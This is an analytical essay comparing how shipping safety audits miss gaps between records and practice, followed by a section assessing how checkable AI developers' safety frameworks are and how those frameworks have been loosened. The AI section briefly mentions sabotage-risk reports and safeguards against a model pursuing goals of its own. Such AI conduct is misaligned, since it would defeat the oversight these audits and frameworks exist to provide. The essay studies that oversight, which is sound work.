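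Bjelle and Sydnes (2019), in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, observed audits at three companies and interviewed ten employees and three auditors. They distinguish structural audits, in which the auditor examines documents, from operational audits, in which the auditor also interviews people and checks whether they follow the rules. They found that the auditors focused on formal documents and got most of their evidence from managers, even though they were not being paid to be lenient.

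The auditors examined emergency management quite differently from how the companies practiced it. Employees said that newcomers learned from experienced colleagues, and that the plans were in the manager's office. One said that some important knowledge, such as who was good at what, was not in any document. Teams sometimes discussed and changed their arrangements before a new project without updating the written plan.

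All three companies received non-conformities for their documents, and two had no relevant emergency plan. Those findings were correct, since the regulations require up-to-date documents, but they don't show whether the teams could have put out a fire. Bjelle and Sydnes conclude that this focus on documents limits how well audits can regulate safety and help companies learn.

The study covers only three companies and one auditor at work, which is a small basis for a general conclusion, and emergency response in a factory is different from running a ship. Still, the study makes it less likely that changing who pays would be enough. Documents are convenient for any auditor because they are available during the visit, are easy to compare with a rule, and can be cited to defend a finding.

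An auditor who relies on documents can overlook poor practice or find fault with good practice. On the cargo ship, the arrival checklists were complete but the crew was not testing the engine, so the auditor passed a ship that should have failed. A Norwegian factory, by contrast, could have a well-practised fire team but no written plan. Its auditor would report a non-conformity, and the company would write a plan and put it in the manager's office. The next auditor would find everything in order, although the team would be no better at fighting fires.

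## Which inspections caught the gap

A shipping company's representative told IMO's experts that some of the company's ships and offices had passed flag State audits with no findings, and that within weeks a port inspector or an oil company's inspector had found 20. Most of those faults were probably there during the audit, since a ship's condition is unlikely to change that much in a few weeks. The later inspectors may simply have been stricter, but they also answered to different people, looked at different evidence and could cost the company more if they were dissatisfied.

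### From the lifeboat to the SMS

Port State control inspectors do not audit a ship's safety management system (SMS). The Paris MoU, an agreement among port authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic, leaves that to the flag State and the company in its *Guidelines for the Port State Control Officer on the ISM Code* (2025). The guidelines add that an SMS may be in a language the inspector can't read, and that it would be inconsistent to examine only the ones an inspector can read. Inspectors therefore start with faults they can see and work back to the SMS.

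Suppose an inspector asks the crew to start a lifeboat engine and nothing happens. The inspection then goes roughly as follows.

1. The inspector records the dead engine as a deficiency, which may be serious enough to detain the ship.
2. The inspector judges whether the fault shows that the SMS has failed. It probably doesn't if a part broke that morning and the crew has already ordered another. It probably does if the engine has rusted solid while the crew signed for a test run every week.
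3. If the SMS has failed, the inspector adds one ISM deficiency to the report, however many faults point to it. For a lesser failure, the company has three months to correct its SMS. For a serious one, which can also consist of several small faults together, the ship stays in port until the flag State has had its safety management audited.
4. After at least three months, an inspector looks again at the areas where the faults were, and can detain the ship if they are no better.

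Signed test records will probably count in a ship's favour with a certification auditor who reads them, but they will count against the ship if an inspector has already tried the engine and found that it doesn't work.

The procedure is weakest when the ship is about to leave. The inspector has to check that the audit took place but should not evaluate the audit report's contents. One port inspector told IMO that you can watch a repaired lifeboat start, but that accepting a repaired safety management system is "kind of an act of trust". IMO's *Guidelines for Port State Control Officers on the ISM Code* (2016) allow a recognised organisation to carry out this audit, so the body that missed the problem may also certify that the company has fixed it.

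Port inspectors are short of time too. One told the IMO's experts that crews are tired and the ship may be sailing in six hours, so inspectors often look at records instead of checking that someone did the work. Company representatives complained that inspectors who are former engineers concentrate on machinery, while former captains concentrate on the bridge. They also complained that inspectors in some countries use inspections to extract bribes.

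Still, inspectors can stop a ship from earning money by detaining it. The Nautical Institute's *Casualties, fatigue and port state control at the IMO* (2025) lists 90,381 inspections and 2,598 detentions worldwide in 2024, a detention rate of 2.87%. The rate in the Paris MoU region was higher, at 4.18% in 2025, and authorities there also banned ships from their ports 19 times that year (Paris MoU, 2026).

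### What the Tokyo figures can show

Between 2013 and 2023, authorities in the Tokyo Memorandum detained ships 10,777 times. In 4,247 of these cases (39.4%), inspectors had also recorded an ISM deficiency, so they blamed the ship's safety management as well as its equipment or crew. Missing certificates seem to explain little of this, because only 140 of the 19,195 ISM deficiencies were coded as certification problems. Most of these ships had presumably passed an ISM audit.

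The trends over those years are harder to interpret. The rates per inspection below are calculated from the totals in IMO's study.

| | 2013 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections with an ISM deficiency | 2,329 | 1,241 | 792 | 909 | 1,190 |
| As a share of all inspections | 7.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| ISM deficiencies per such inspection | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
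| Share of such inspections that led to detention | 24.8% | 25.2% | 26.8% | 36.2% | 37.6% |

The number of ISM deficiencies fell from 3,100 to 1,190, or by 62%, which looks like a great improvement in safety management. Some of it is a change in counting. In December 2016 IMO told inspectors to record several related faults as only one ISM deficiency. If inspectors in 2023 had still recorded 1.33 for each inspection that found any, the total would have been about 1,584. The change in counting therefore accounts for roughly 400 of the 1,910 that disappeared, or about a fifth. (The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* gives 1,314 ISM deficiencies for 2023, which would make the effect smaller still.)

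The counting rule can't explain why the number of inspections with any ISM deficiency fell by half. That number had already dropped by 21% in 2016, before IMO issued the rule. Ships may have improved, since deficiencies of all kinds fell by about 20% between 2013 and 2023 on nearly the same number of inspections. But ISM findings fell much faster, so inspectors probably also became more reluctant to blame the safety management system for a fault. We can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

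A change in how inspectors code deficiencies may also explain part of the rise in detentions. IMO describes an increasing trend from 24.8% to 37.6%, but the share stayed between 23% and 27% for nine years and then jumped in 2022. A new code for faults in multiple elements of the ISM Code first appears in the data that year and makes up 41% of all ISM deficiencies. A sudden decline in the condition of ships doesn't fit the timing, because the detention rate for all ships rose from 2.91% to 4.32% in 2023, when the share hardly moved. Inspectors may have started to save the ISM label for serious cases, which would raise the share that they detain and lower the number of findings.

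So the Tokyo data are good evidence that certified ships have serious faults in safety management, but they don't reliably show whether the problem is growing. Tokyo MOU members carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025 and detained ships 1,255 times. In its report, the Tokyo MOU complains of a constantly high number of ISM-related detentions.

Port inspectors also seem to share some of the auditors' blind spots. Of the ISM deficiencies they recorded in the Tokyo region between 2019 and 2023, a third fell under codes for "other" or multiple elements. Among the rest, maintenance made up about 37% and personnel about 9%. Certification auditors found a similar pattern on ships, although personnel problems were far more common among the causes of British accidents. Inspectors who start from a physical fault will find poor maintenance more easily than poor training.

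A company can also escape some of the pressure by changing the ship's identity. The Tokyo MOU lists 52 ships that authorities detained at least three times within twelve months. On that list, 32 ships appear under more than one name, flag or company, and 20 under more than one flag. A ship can get an interim certificate when a new company takes it over, and inspectors in the Paris MOU region should not consider the ISM aspect on a ship with one. Since January 2026 the Tokyo MOU has planned to publish quarterly lists of high-performing and under-performing companies, which should make it harder for a company to leave its record behind with an old ship.

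The Tokyo MOU also publishes how often inspectors hold each recognised organisation partly responsible for a detention. Between 2023 and 2025, they held the Union Bureau of Shipping partly responsible 27 times in 651 inspections of ships it had certified, and the China Classification Society three times in 9,686. These figures cover all of the organisations' work, not only ISM audits, and the fleets differ. But unlike IMO's audit data, they identify the certifiers.

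### Findings depend on what inspectors look for

From September to November 2007, the Paris MoU ran a special campaign on the ISM Code, with extra questions at each inspection. By then the Code had applied to every type of ship it covers for at least five years. Inspectors found ISM deficiencies in about one in five inspections and detained 176 ships. That deficiency rate is well above the 7.5% in the Tokyo region in 2013, although the regions, years and recording rules differ.

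Part of the difference is probably that inspectors find more of whatever they are told to look for. The Tokyo MOU ran an inspection campaign on ballast water in 2025, and recorded deficiencies in that category rose from 1,004 to 3,252 in a year. Ballast water management can't have worsened that much in a year. A low number of ISM findings in an ordinary year may therefore mean that inspectors were looking for other problems.

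The 2007 campaign mostly checked whether a ship had an SMS and whether its officers knew about it. Inspectors asked, for example, whether senior officers could identify the company responsible for the ship and whether the crew had recorded its drills. A ship could pass both checks even if nobody followed the procedures. The campaign probably missed many such ships, so the problems it found are better read as a minimum.

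### Inspectors who work for the customer

Oil companies have shared tanker inspections since 1993 through the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE), run by their association, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum. One company's inspector examines a tanker, and other companies can read the report before they charter it. The tanker's operator requests the inspection, so it knows the inspector is coming, and pays for it, as it would for a certification audit. But the report is for companies that may put their own cargo on the ship, and they have good reason to want a strict inspector because that cargo could spill.

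SIRE alone did not close the gap between records and practice. Major oil companies trusted the two tanker companies that Bhattacharya studied, despite the falsified forms on their ships. In 2024 the oil companies replaced SIRE with SIRE 2.0, which puts more emphasis on what crews do. Software assembles a different set of questions for each inspection, based partly on the ship's type and history. The inspector assesses equipment, procedures and people separately. To assess people, the inspector watches a task or asks a crew member to demonstrate or explain one, and grades the result against normal expectations. Inspectors usually come while the tanker is handling cargo, so they can watch the crew at work.

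This should make it much harder to do well with forms alone. On the invented cargo ship, an officer who had never tested the engine in reverse would struggle to demonstrate the test, but one who knows the test and usually skips it could still demonstrate it. Observation is therefore better at catching missing skill than skipped tests. SIRE 2.0 has no pass mark, and each oil company decides whether to hire the ship. The reports go to potential customers, not the public, so outsiders can't easily check how often SIRE 2.0 finds faults that ISM auditors missed.

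The offshore industry publishes more about its inspections. Its eCMID system works similarly for vessels that supply oil rigs, lay pipes or handle anchors. Accredited inspectors fill in a standard questionnaire, the operator can comment on the findings, and clients read the report. IMCA (2025), the trade association for offshore marine contractors, analysed 896 inspections of larger vessels in the year to April 2025.

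Only 20 of those vessels lacked a valid ISM certificate, but 75 did not adequately control entry into enclosed spaces, such as tanks. So at least 55 vessels with this fault were not among those 20. Some may not have needed a certificate, because the Code covers only international voyages, but most probably had one. Likewise, at least ten of the 30 vessels with no permit-to-work system in use were not among those 20. These omissions are serious because 358 people have died in enclosed spaces on ships since 1996, according to figures that IMCA cites.

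IMCA also reports that 73 vessels had high-risk findings. The full total must be higher, because 98 vessels lacked a valid pilot ladder certificate, which IMCA also classes as high-risk. The high-risk label is new, so the 73 may come only from inspections that used the latest questionnaire. The vessels were not a random sample either, so the counts of particular faults are more useful than any overall failure rate.

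Much of the eCMID evidence still comes from records. For instance, inspectors found that 87 vessels had no records showing that the crew inspected the pilot ladder before every use. The crews might not have inspected the ladders, or they might have done so without writing it down. If a company responds by introducing a new form, the next inspector will find complete records whether or not anyone inspects the ladder.

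### Looking again after *El Faro*

On 1 October 2015, the American cargo ship *El Faro* sank in a hurricane near the Bahamas, and all 33 people on board died. The US Coast Guard had delegated much of the ship's inspection to a classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping, under the Alternate Compliance Program. After the sinking, the Coast Guard's own inspectors re-examined other ships that had passed under the program.

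One was *El Yunque*, a sister ship with the same owner. Its certificates were valid, but inspectors found severe corrosion in the trunks that ventilated its cargo holds. Water can enter a ship through such openings in heavy seas. The owner later scrapped the ship. The Coast Guard's board of investigation reported in 2017 that other ships in the programme were also in poor condition, and the Coast Guard decided to supervise classification societies more closely.

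A reinspection like this tests the certifier as well as the ship. If government inspectors regularly repeated a random sample of each society's inspections, they could estimate how often the society passed ships it should have failed. The Coast Guard instead reinspected *El Yunque* and other old ships because it had particular reasons to worry about them. Its results therefore show that ships with valid certificates could have serious faults, but not how often they did.

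Reinspection works best for faults that last. A second inspector can still find corrosion, but a checklist that an officer completed an hour late will look the same to both inspectors. In this case, the reinspection also happened only in response to 33 deaths.

### Princess Cruises and the teams that came first

In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* discovered that colleagues were using a hidden pipe to pump oily waste into the sea. He reported it to the British authorities when the ship reached Southampton. US prosecutors later found that the crew had also run clean seawater through the discharge equipment so that the digital record would show a legal discharge.

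Princess Cruises pleaded guilty to seven felony charges in December 2016 and agreed to pay $40 million. A court put the company on probation for five years, with supervision that extended to other cruise lines owned by its parent, Carnival. A court-appointed monitor followed the companies' conduct, and outside auditors visited ships and offices. This supervision was far more intrusive than an ISM audit, and a judge could punish the company for misleading the monitor or the auditors.

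Even so, in 2019 Princess and Carnival admitted violating the probation, and Princess agreed to pay another $20 million. Among other things, the company had falsified training records and sent undisclosed teams to ships ahead of the auditors to prevent bad findings. In 2022 Princess admitted violating probation again by failing to set up a properly independent office for internal investigations.

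Repairing a ship just before an audit improves that ship, at least for a while, but it makes the audit unreliable evidence about the other ships. Suppose 30 ships in a fleet of 100 have serious faults, and the auditors plan to visit ten, three of them faulty. If the company repairs those three first, the auditors find no serious faults and the company appears to have no problem, although 27 faulty ships remain at sea.

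Surprise visits would help, though a cruise ship's timetable is public and auditors still need permission to board. Unlike an ordinary auditor, a monitor who follows a company for years can compare its ships and ask what happened before each audit. That kind of supervision is expensive, and in this case it began only after a criminal conviction.

### Evidence the crew did not write

Most large ships have a voyage data recorder, which stores bridge conversations, radar images, position, speed and engine orders. Recorders of the type required since 2014 keep at least 30 days of data. An auditor could choose an arrival from the past month and check whether the engine ran in reverse when the officer ticked the box for that test. Some companies already use recordings to review how their officers navigate.

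Recordings can also explain why people acted as they did. Searchers recovered *El Faro*'s recorder from the seabed, and investigators listened to 26 hours of conversation in which the master and officers discussed the storm and the route, which no logbook would have contained. But the recorder picks up sound only on the bridge, so it can't show whether anyone tested the air in a tank. Officers who expect managers to listen to the recordings may have difficult conversations elsewhere. Equipment can produce a false record too, as it did with the seawater on *Caribbean Princess*.

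DNV reports that an IMO group is studying whether bridge watch alarms should record when they were on. An auditor could compare that record with the officers' log. This would have helped on the ship where officers logged the alarm as in use every day but always left the key in it.

A drill lets an auditor see directly whether a crew can do something. A port inspector told IMO that good crews can demonstrate what the inspector asks for very quickly, because they know their system. The auditor should choose the emergency on the day, since a crew can rehearse one that it expects. Grading a drill is harder. A company representative complained about inspectors who detained ships because, in their opinion, the crew had not done a drill correctly. A written standard for each drill would make such decisions easier to defend, although crews might then practise only what the standard covers.

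Findings on rest hours can depend heavily on where the evidence comes from. IMO's study cites a comparison of port inspections with a survey of 4,860 seafarers. Port inspectors in a special campaign found at least 90% compliance with the rules on work and rest, while the survey found between 11.7% and 16.1%. The seafarers who answered may have been more tired than average, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Inspectors were probably relying on the logs that many seafarers say they adjust.

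Inspectors could also check rest logs against ports' own records. The hypothetical mate in the earlier example helped moor the ship from 08:00 to 09:00 and logged the hour as rest. A terminal's records would show when the ship came alongside, and the ship's list of mooring duties would probably show that the mate had to be on deck. Neither record would show the hour the mate spent planning the next passage, so the check would expose only one of the two false hours, but one is enough to show that the log is unreliable.

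Even then, the inspector might not be able to detain the ship. The Nautical Institute reports that some governments told an IMO sub-committee in 2025 that past records may indicate an ISM problem, but the crew often can't correct past failures, such as sleep missed last month, to secure the ship's release. Inspectors then record a deficiency without detaining the ship, which gives the company little reason to hire a third watchkeeper.

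Crew members are another source of information, if they are rewarded for reporting. In oil-dumping cases, American courts can award up to half of certain fines to people whose information led to a conviction. The engineer from *Caribbean Princess* received about $1 million. Seafarers on short contracts usually risk their next job by reporting a problem, but a payment of that size can exceed many years' wages.

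Rewards for seafarers have produced evidence that an inspector would not have found in an afternoon, including photographs of hidden pipes. But they depend on a criminal case in a country that offers them, and on a fine large enough to share. They would do little about an officer who skips half a checklist. They may also give a seafarer a reason to collect evidence quietly until the ship reaches an American port, instead of telling the company at once.

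### Changing who pays the auditor

These inspections all differ from certification audits in several ways, so they can't show how much any one difference matters. An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, in western India, comes closer. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, much as shipping companies choose and pay recognised organisations.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, they randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

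Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The same auditing firms could report falsely under the old arrangement and truthfully under the new one, so choosing more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement.

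The factories responded by cutting their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. This is better evidence than anything available for ISM audits, because factories were randomly assigned to the new kind of audit.

The study by Duflo and colleagues doesn't show that having someone other than the customer pay the auditor would be enough, because it changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking together. The Norwegian emergency auditors had no customer to lose and still relied mostly on documents. The repeat measurements therefore plausibly mattered a great deal, since they gave auditors a reason to do the work as well as removing a reason to lie.

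Simply inspecting more often seems to achieve less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator inspected randomly chosen factories more than twice as often as others. Inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator was no more likely to identify the most extreme polluters or impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

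The pollution audits were much easier to check than ISM audits because a second team could measure the same chimney. Nobody can repeat last month's tank entry, but a second ISM auditor could ask for another drill, test another lifeboat or interview different members of the crew. Port State control is already a partial repeat check.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who sends the inspector | Notice | Main evidence | Sanction | What it found | Main weakness |
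| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port State control | Government of the port | Usually none, though ships can guess when one is likely | Equipment, certificates and some drills | Detention, and in some regions a ban | ISM deficiencies in 39.4% of Tokyo detentions, 2013–2023 | Little time, and release depends on another audit |
| SIRE 2.0 | An oil company, at the operator's request | Yes, but not of the exact questions | Equipment, procedures and crew at work | Loss of charters | Reports are not public | Crews can behave differently while someone watches |
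| eCMID | Usually the operator or a client | Usually yes | Equipment, documents and interviews | Loss of contracts | 75 of 896 vessels did not adequately control entry into enclosed spaces | Much of the evidence is documentary |
| Coast Guard reinspection | The flag State's own government | Varies | Physical condition | Orders to repair or stay in port | Severe corrosion on a certified sister ship of *El Faro* | Came after a disaster, and not from a random sample |
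| Princess Cruises probation | A court | Often enough for the company to prepare | Repeated audits and access to the company | Further fines and court orders | False training records and teams sent ahead of auditors | Expensive, and requires a conviction |
| Gujarat trial | A central pool, at random | Auditors did not know which readings a second team would repeat | Pollution measurements | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors, and the regulator's penalties for factories | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance | Measures chimneys, which are easier to check than conduct |

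In the types of inspection that found the most problems, someone other than the inspected company has a use for bad news, and the inspector can look at evidence besides the company's own account. Not all of these inspections are independently paid for or unannounced. A tanker operator pays for its SIRE inspection and knows when it is coming. Certification auditors could get access to other evidence fairly cheaply, but giving someone outside the company a use for their bad news would require changing who hires them or who checks their work.

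### What IMO is changing

IMO's experts advised observing drills and making remote audits exceptional, which would give auditors more evidence other than the crew's own records. A drill would add perhaps an hour or two to the visit. The experts' advice on time frames for audits therefore matters too, because an auditor who is short of time might make room for the drill by talking to fewer people.

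The experts also proposed a procedure for reporting breaches of the ISM Code to the authorities, like the existing one for complaints about seafarers' working conditions. It would offer no reward, but people could use it to report the ordinary shortcuts that never lead to a criminal case.

IMO's *MSC 110th session* records that its safety committee agreed in June 2025 to revise the guidelines for governments and companies by 2028. The committee also wanted more consistent enforcement, with help from port State control. Work began in July 2026. According to DNV, a correspondence group will report to the responsible sub-committee's next session, and the sub-committee should consider draft amendments at the session after that. The sub-committee has identified areas to examine, but DNV does not report a decision on drills.

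Remote methods may still have a place. IMCA (2024) described draft IMO guidance that would let auditors consider them when a company adds a new type of ship to an interim Document of Compliance. At the time, IMO planned to adopt the guidance in December 2025. An auditor can review an office's documents on a screen with little loss. At the 2026 session the sub-committee also endorsed a system for deciding which items in technical surveys inspectors can check remotely. Its members want to keep port State control distinct from the work of flag States and recognised organisations, so certification auditors will probably remain the only outsiders whose job is to examine the whole SMS. IMO could use the new guidelines to tell those auditors to ask for a drill, but guidelines only advise governments, so it would have to amend the Code to make the drill compulsory.

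## What AI developers have promised and what they have done

An auditor can ask a ship's crew to perform a drill and compare what they do with a written procedure. Nobody can check an AI developer that way unless its framework is specific enough for departures from it to be noticed. The best-known frameworks contain some specific commitments, but the ones that would be most burdensome to keep depend largely on the developer's own judgement.

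On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 8 July, as current. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April, which introduced "tracked capability levels". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses that model against these levels. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds to its new model, Astra.

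### Which promises an outsider can check

The table takes commitments from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Developer | Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Yes, from the dates |
| Anthropic | Show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees | Not without access to the company |
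| Anthropic | Delay a "highly capable" model if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | No, because Anthropic judges both conditions |
| Google | Assess a new frontier model before its first release outside the company | Partly, but Google may skip the assessment for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers |
| Google | Protect a dangerous model's weights to a recommended security level, or judge the existing security adequate | No |
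| OpenAI | Before releasing a model with "High" capability, have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Partly, since outsiders can attack the safeguards but can't settle what is sufficient |
| OpenAI | For a "Critical" model, have such safeguards during development as well | No |

Anthropic seems to be keeping to its reporting schedule. Its first Risk Report dates from February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. Judging by the months alone, though, the August report could have been a few days late.

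Google's text is the hardest to hold a company to, because it says Google conducts its risk management process "as appropriate" and involves external parties "where required or appropriate". An outsider can see whether Google consulted anyone but not whether it should have. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique published on Substack, welcomes the new capability levels and a higher security standard, but finds the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that OpenAI's text "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advice of the internal group that reviews the safeguards.

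All three developers' frameworks let them do less if their competitors do less. Google can judge its security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promises to acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic's duty to delay also depends on what its rivals are doing. Shipping companies have no such option under the mandatory conventions.

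*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most developers had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause. The grades for Anthropic and Google are for earlier versions of their frameworks. All the grades measure only the text of the frameworks, not whether developers follow them or how careful they are in practice.

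The wording of a promise affects how easily outsiders can check it, as Meta and xAI show. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. To check whether Meta kept this promise, an outsider would have to know what the model could do and that no other tool could do it. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline (TechCrunch, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, 2025) and did not publish the revised version until August. Outsiders could detect this breach from the date alone.

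### Four missed steps at Anthropic

The most detailed list of lapses is Anthropic's account of its own. In October 2024, a year after adopting its first policy, the company reviewed how well it had followed that policy. The result is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

| What the first policy required | What Anthropic did | What Anthropic changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
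| Use the tests of autonomy named in the policy | Used other tests without updating the policy | Rewrote the ambiguous passage |
| Try hard to bring out a model's abilities | Left out some basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step | Began tracking these gaps |
| Leave a sixfold safety margin for further scaling | Ran tests in one area that were not designed to establish the margin | Dropped the sixfold figure |

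Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It said it made its changes because the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing, the replacement tests were better, and nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin with confidence.

Anthropic reported these breaches itself, which is slight evidence against drift. Nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about the three days. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic closed the gap between policy and practice at least partly by changing the policy's text, much as a shipping company might delete a step that its crews had stopped performing. The new six-month interval is the clearest example of policy weakening, though the reason for it is sensible.

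The missing test techniques are more worrying than the late tests because they could make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's internal report had disclosed these limitations, so the records described what people did. Without that disclosure, this would have been the same kind of paperwork compliance that a signed permit conceals on a ship.

### The end of the unconditional pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

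Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other contains steps the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that pausing is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. This argument is strongest when several developers are close together and a pause by one would barely slow the rest. It is weaker when one developer is well ahead, and the policy does require Anthropic to delay if it has such a lead. But this duty applies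 only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell. If it doesn't know how advanced its competitors' secret models are, it has no duty to wait.

Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". This means it relaxed the rule in advance, so that a decision it might make later would comply. That fits the definition of policy weakening, although Anthropic announced and defended the change openly.

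The timing strengthens the suspicion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have triggered further duties under the old policy, which Anthropic replaced two weeks later. However, Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for one to cross the threshold, and it published such a report on the same day as the announcement.

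The new version also added duties. Anthropic must publish its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must acknowledge when it thinks the risks are high in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on the argument that its competitors are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve. These duties help outsiders see Anthropic's reasoning but do not require it to stop.

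### Rules that changed just before they applied

Some smaller revisions came shortly before the old text would have become inconvenient. Anthropic made two relevant changes to its policy in the two months before 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time. ASL-3 is its package of stronger protections for models that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

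On 31 March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below, which would have required ASL-4 tests before it built an ASL-3 model. It said the promise added needless complexity because dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect a model against. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect that danger.

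The argument about insiders is reasonable for a danger that requires many users. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, because its explanation doesn't depend on new evidence. Both changes seem to weaken the policy, though the stronger safeguards did go into effect.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more than once. Since July 2026 the test has been whether overall AI progress is running at about double its earlier rate, largely because AI does the research. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold. If a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and automated research doubled it again, progress would continue at its old rate. That would not meet the progress test, even though AI was contributing half of the progress. Anthropic defends this by saying that it wants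 to detect runaway acceleration, and a constant rate is no sign of that.

The definition determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when a heavily redacted Risk Report must have outside review and when the duty to delay can apply. Changing the definition can loosen several of the policy's duties without altering their wording.

Google's framework allows thresholds to change without a new version of the framework. Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, Google investigates, and if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level, its response may include updating the threshold. This may be sensible if the threshold was badly calibrated. But an outsider who sees only that a model stayed below the threshold would also need to know whether the threshold had recently been raised.

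OpenAI relaxed its framework mainly by narrowing its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle the problem outside the framework, for example through its rules on political campaigning. Moving a risk to another document removes it from the tests and thresholds that govern releases, though it does not necessarily reduce protection. Google still includes harmful manipulation in its framework.

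### Late reports and a disputed release

In 2025 some developers published model cards or system cards, their reports on new models, late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published its model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model".

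Google and OpenAI had promised reports on significant new models, but each decided which of its models counted, so whether these were open breaches depends on the labels. Google's "experimental" label is a weak excuse when anyone can use the model, because the label doesn't make a dangerous ability less dangerous. OpenAI's reply is better if GPT-4.1 was no more capable than models it had already tested, though a report would have been the natural place to show that. Neither case is evidence of drift, since everyone could see that the report was missing.

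A more serious allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. According to Fortune, OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing goals of its own), and that OpenAI had not applied them.

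OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its safety report on the model, it called the wording ambiguous and said it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, an ability its tests had not found. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when the text was new, shared the Midas Project's reading that the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards of this kind.

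This was an open breach if the Midas Project is right, or compliance with a badly drafted rule if OpenAI is. The critics knew what OpenAI had left out because its report disclosed it. An auditor could quite easily establish what OpenAI did, but would still need someone with authority to decide what the rule means.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

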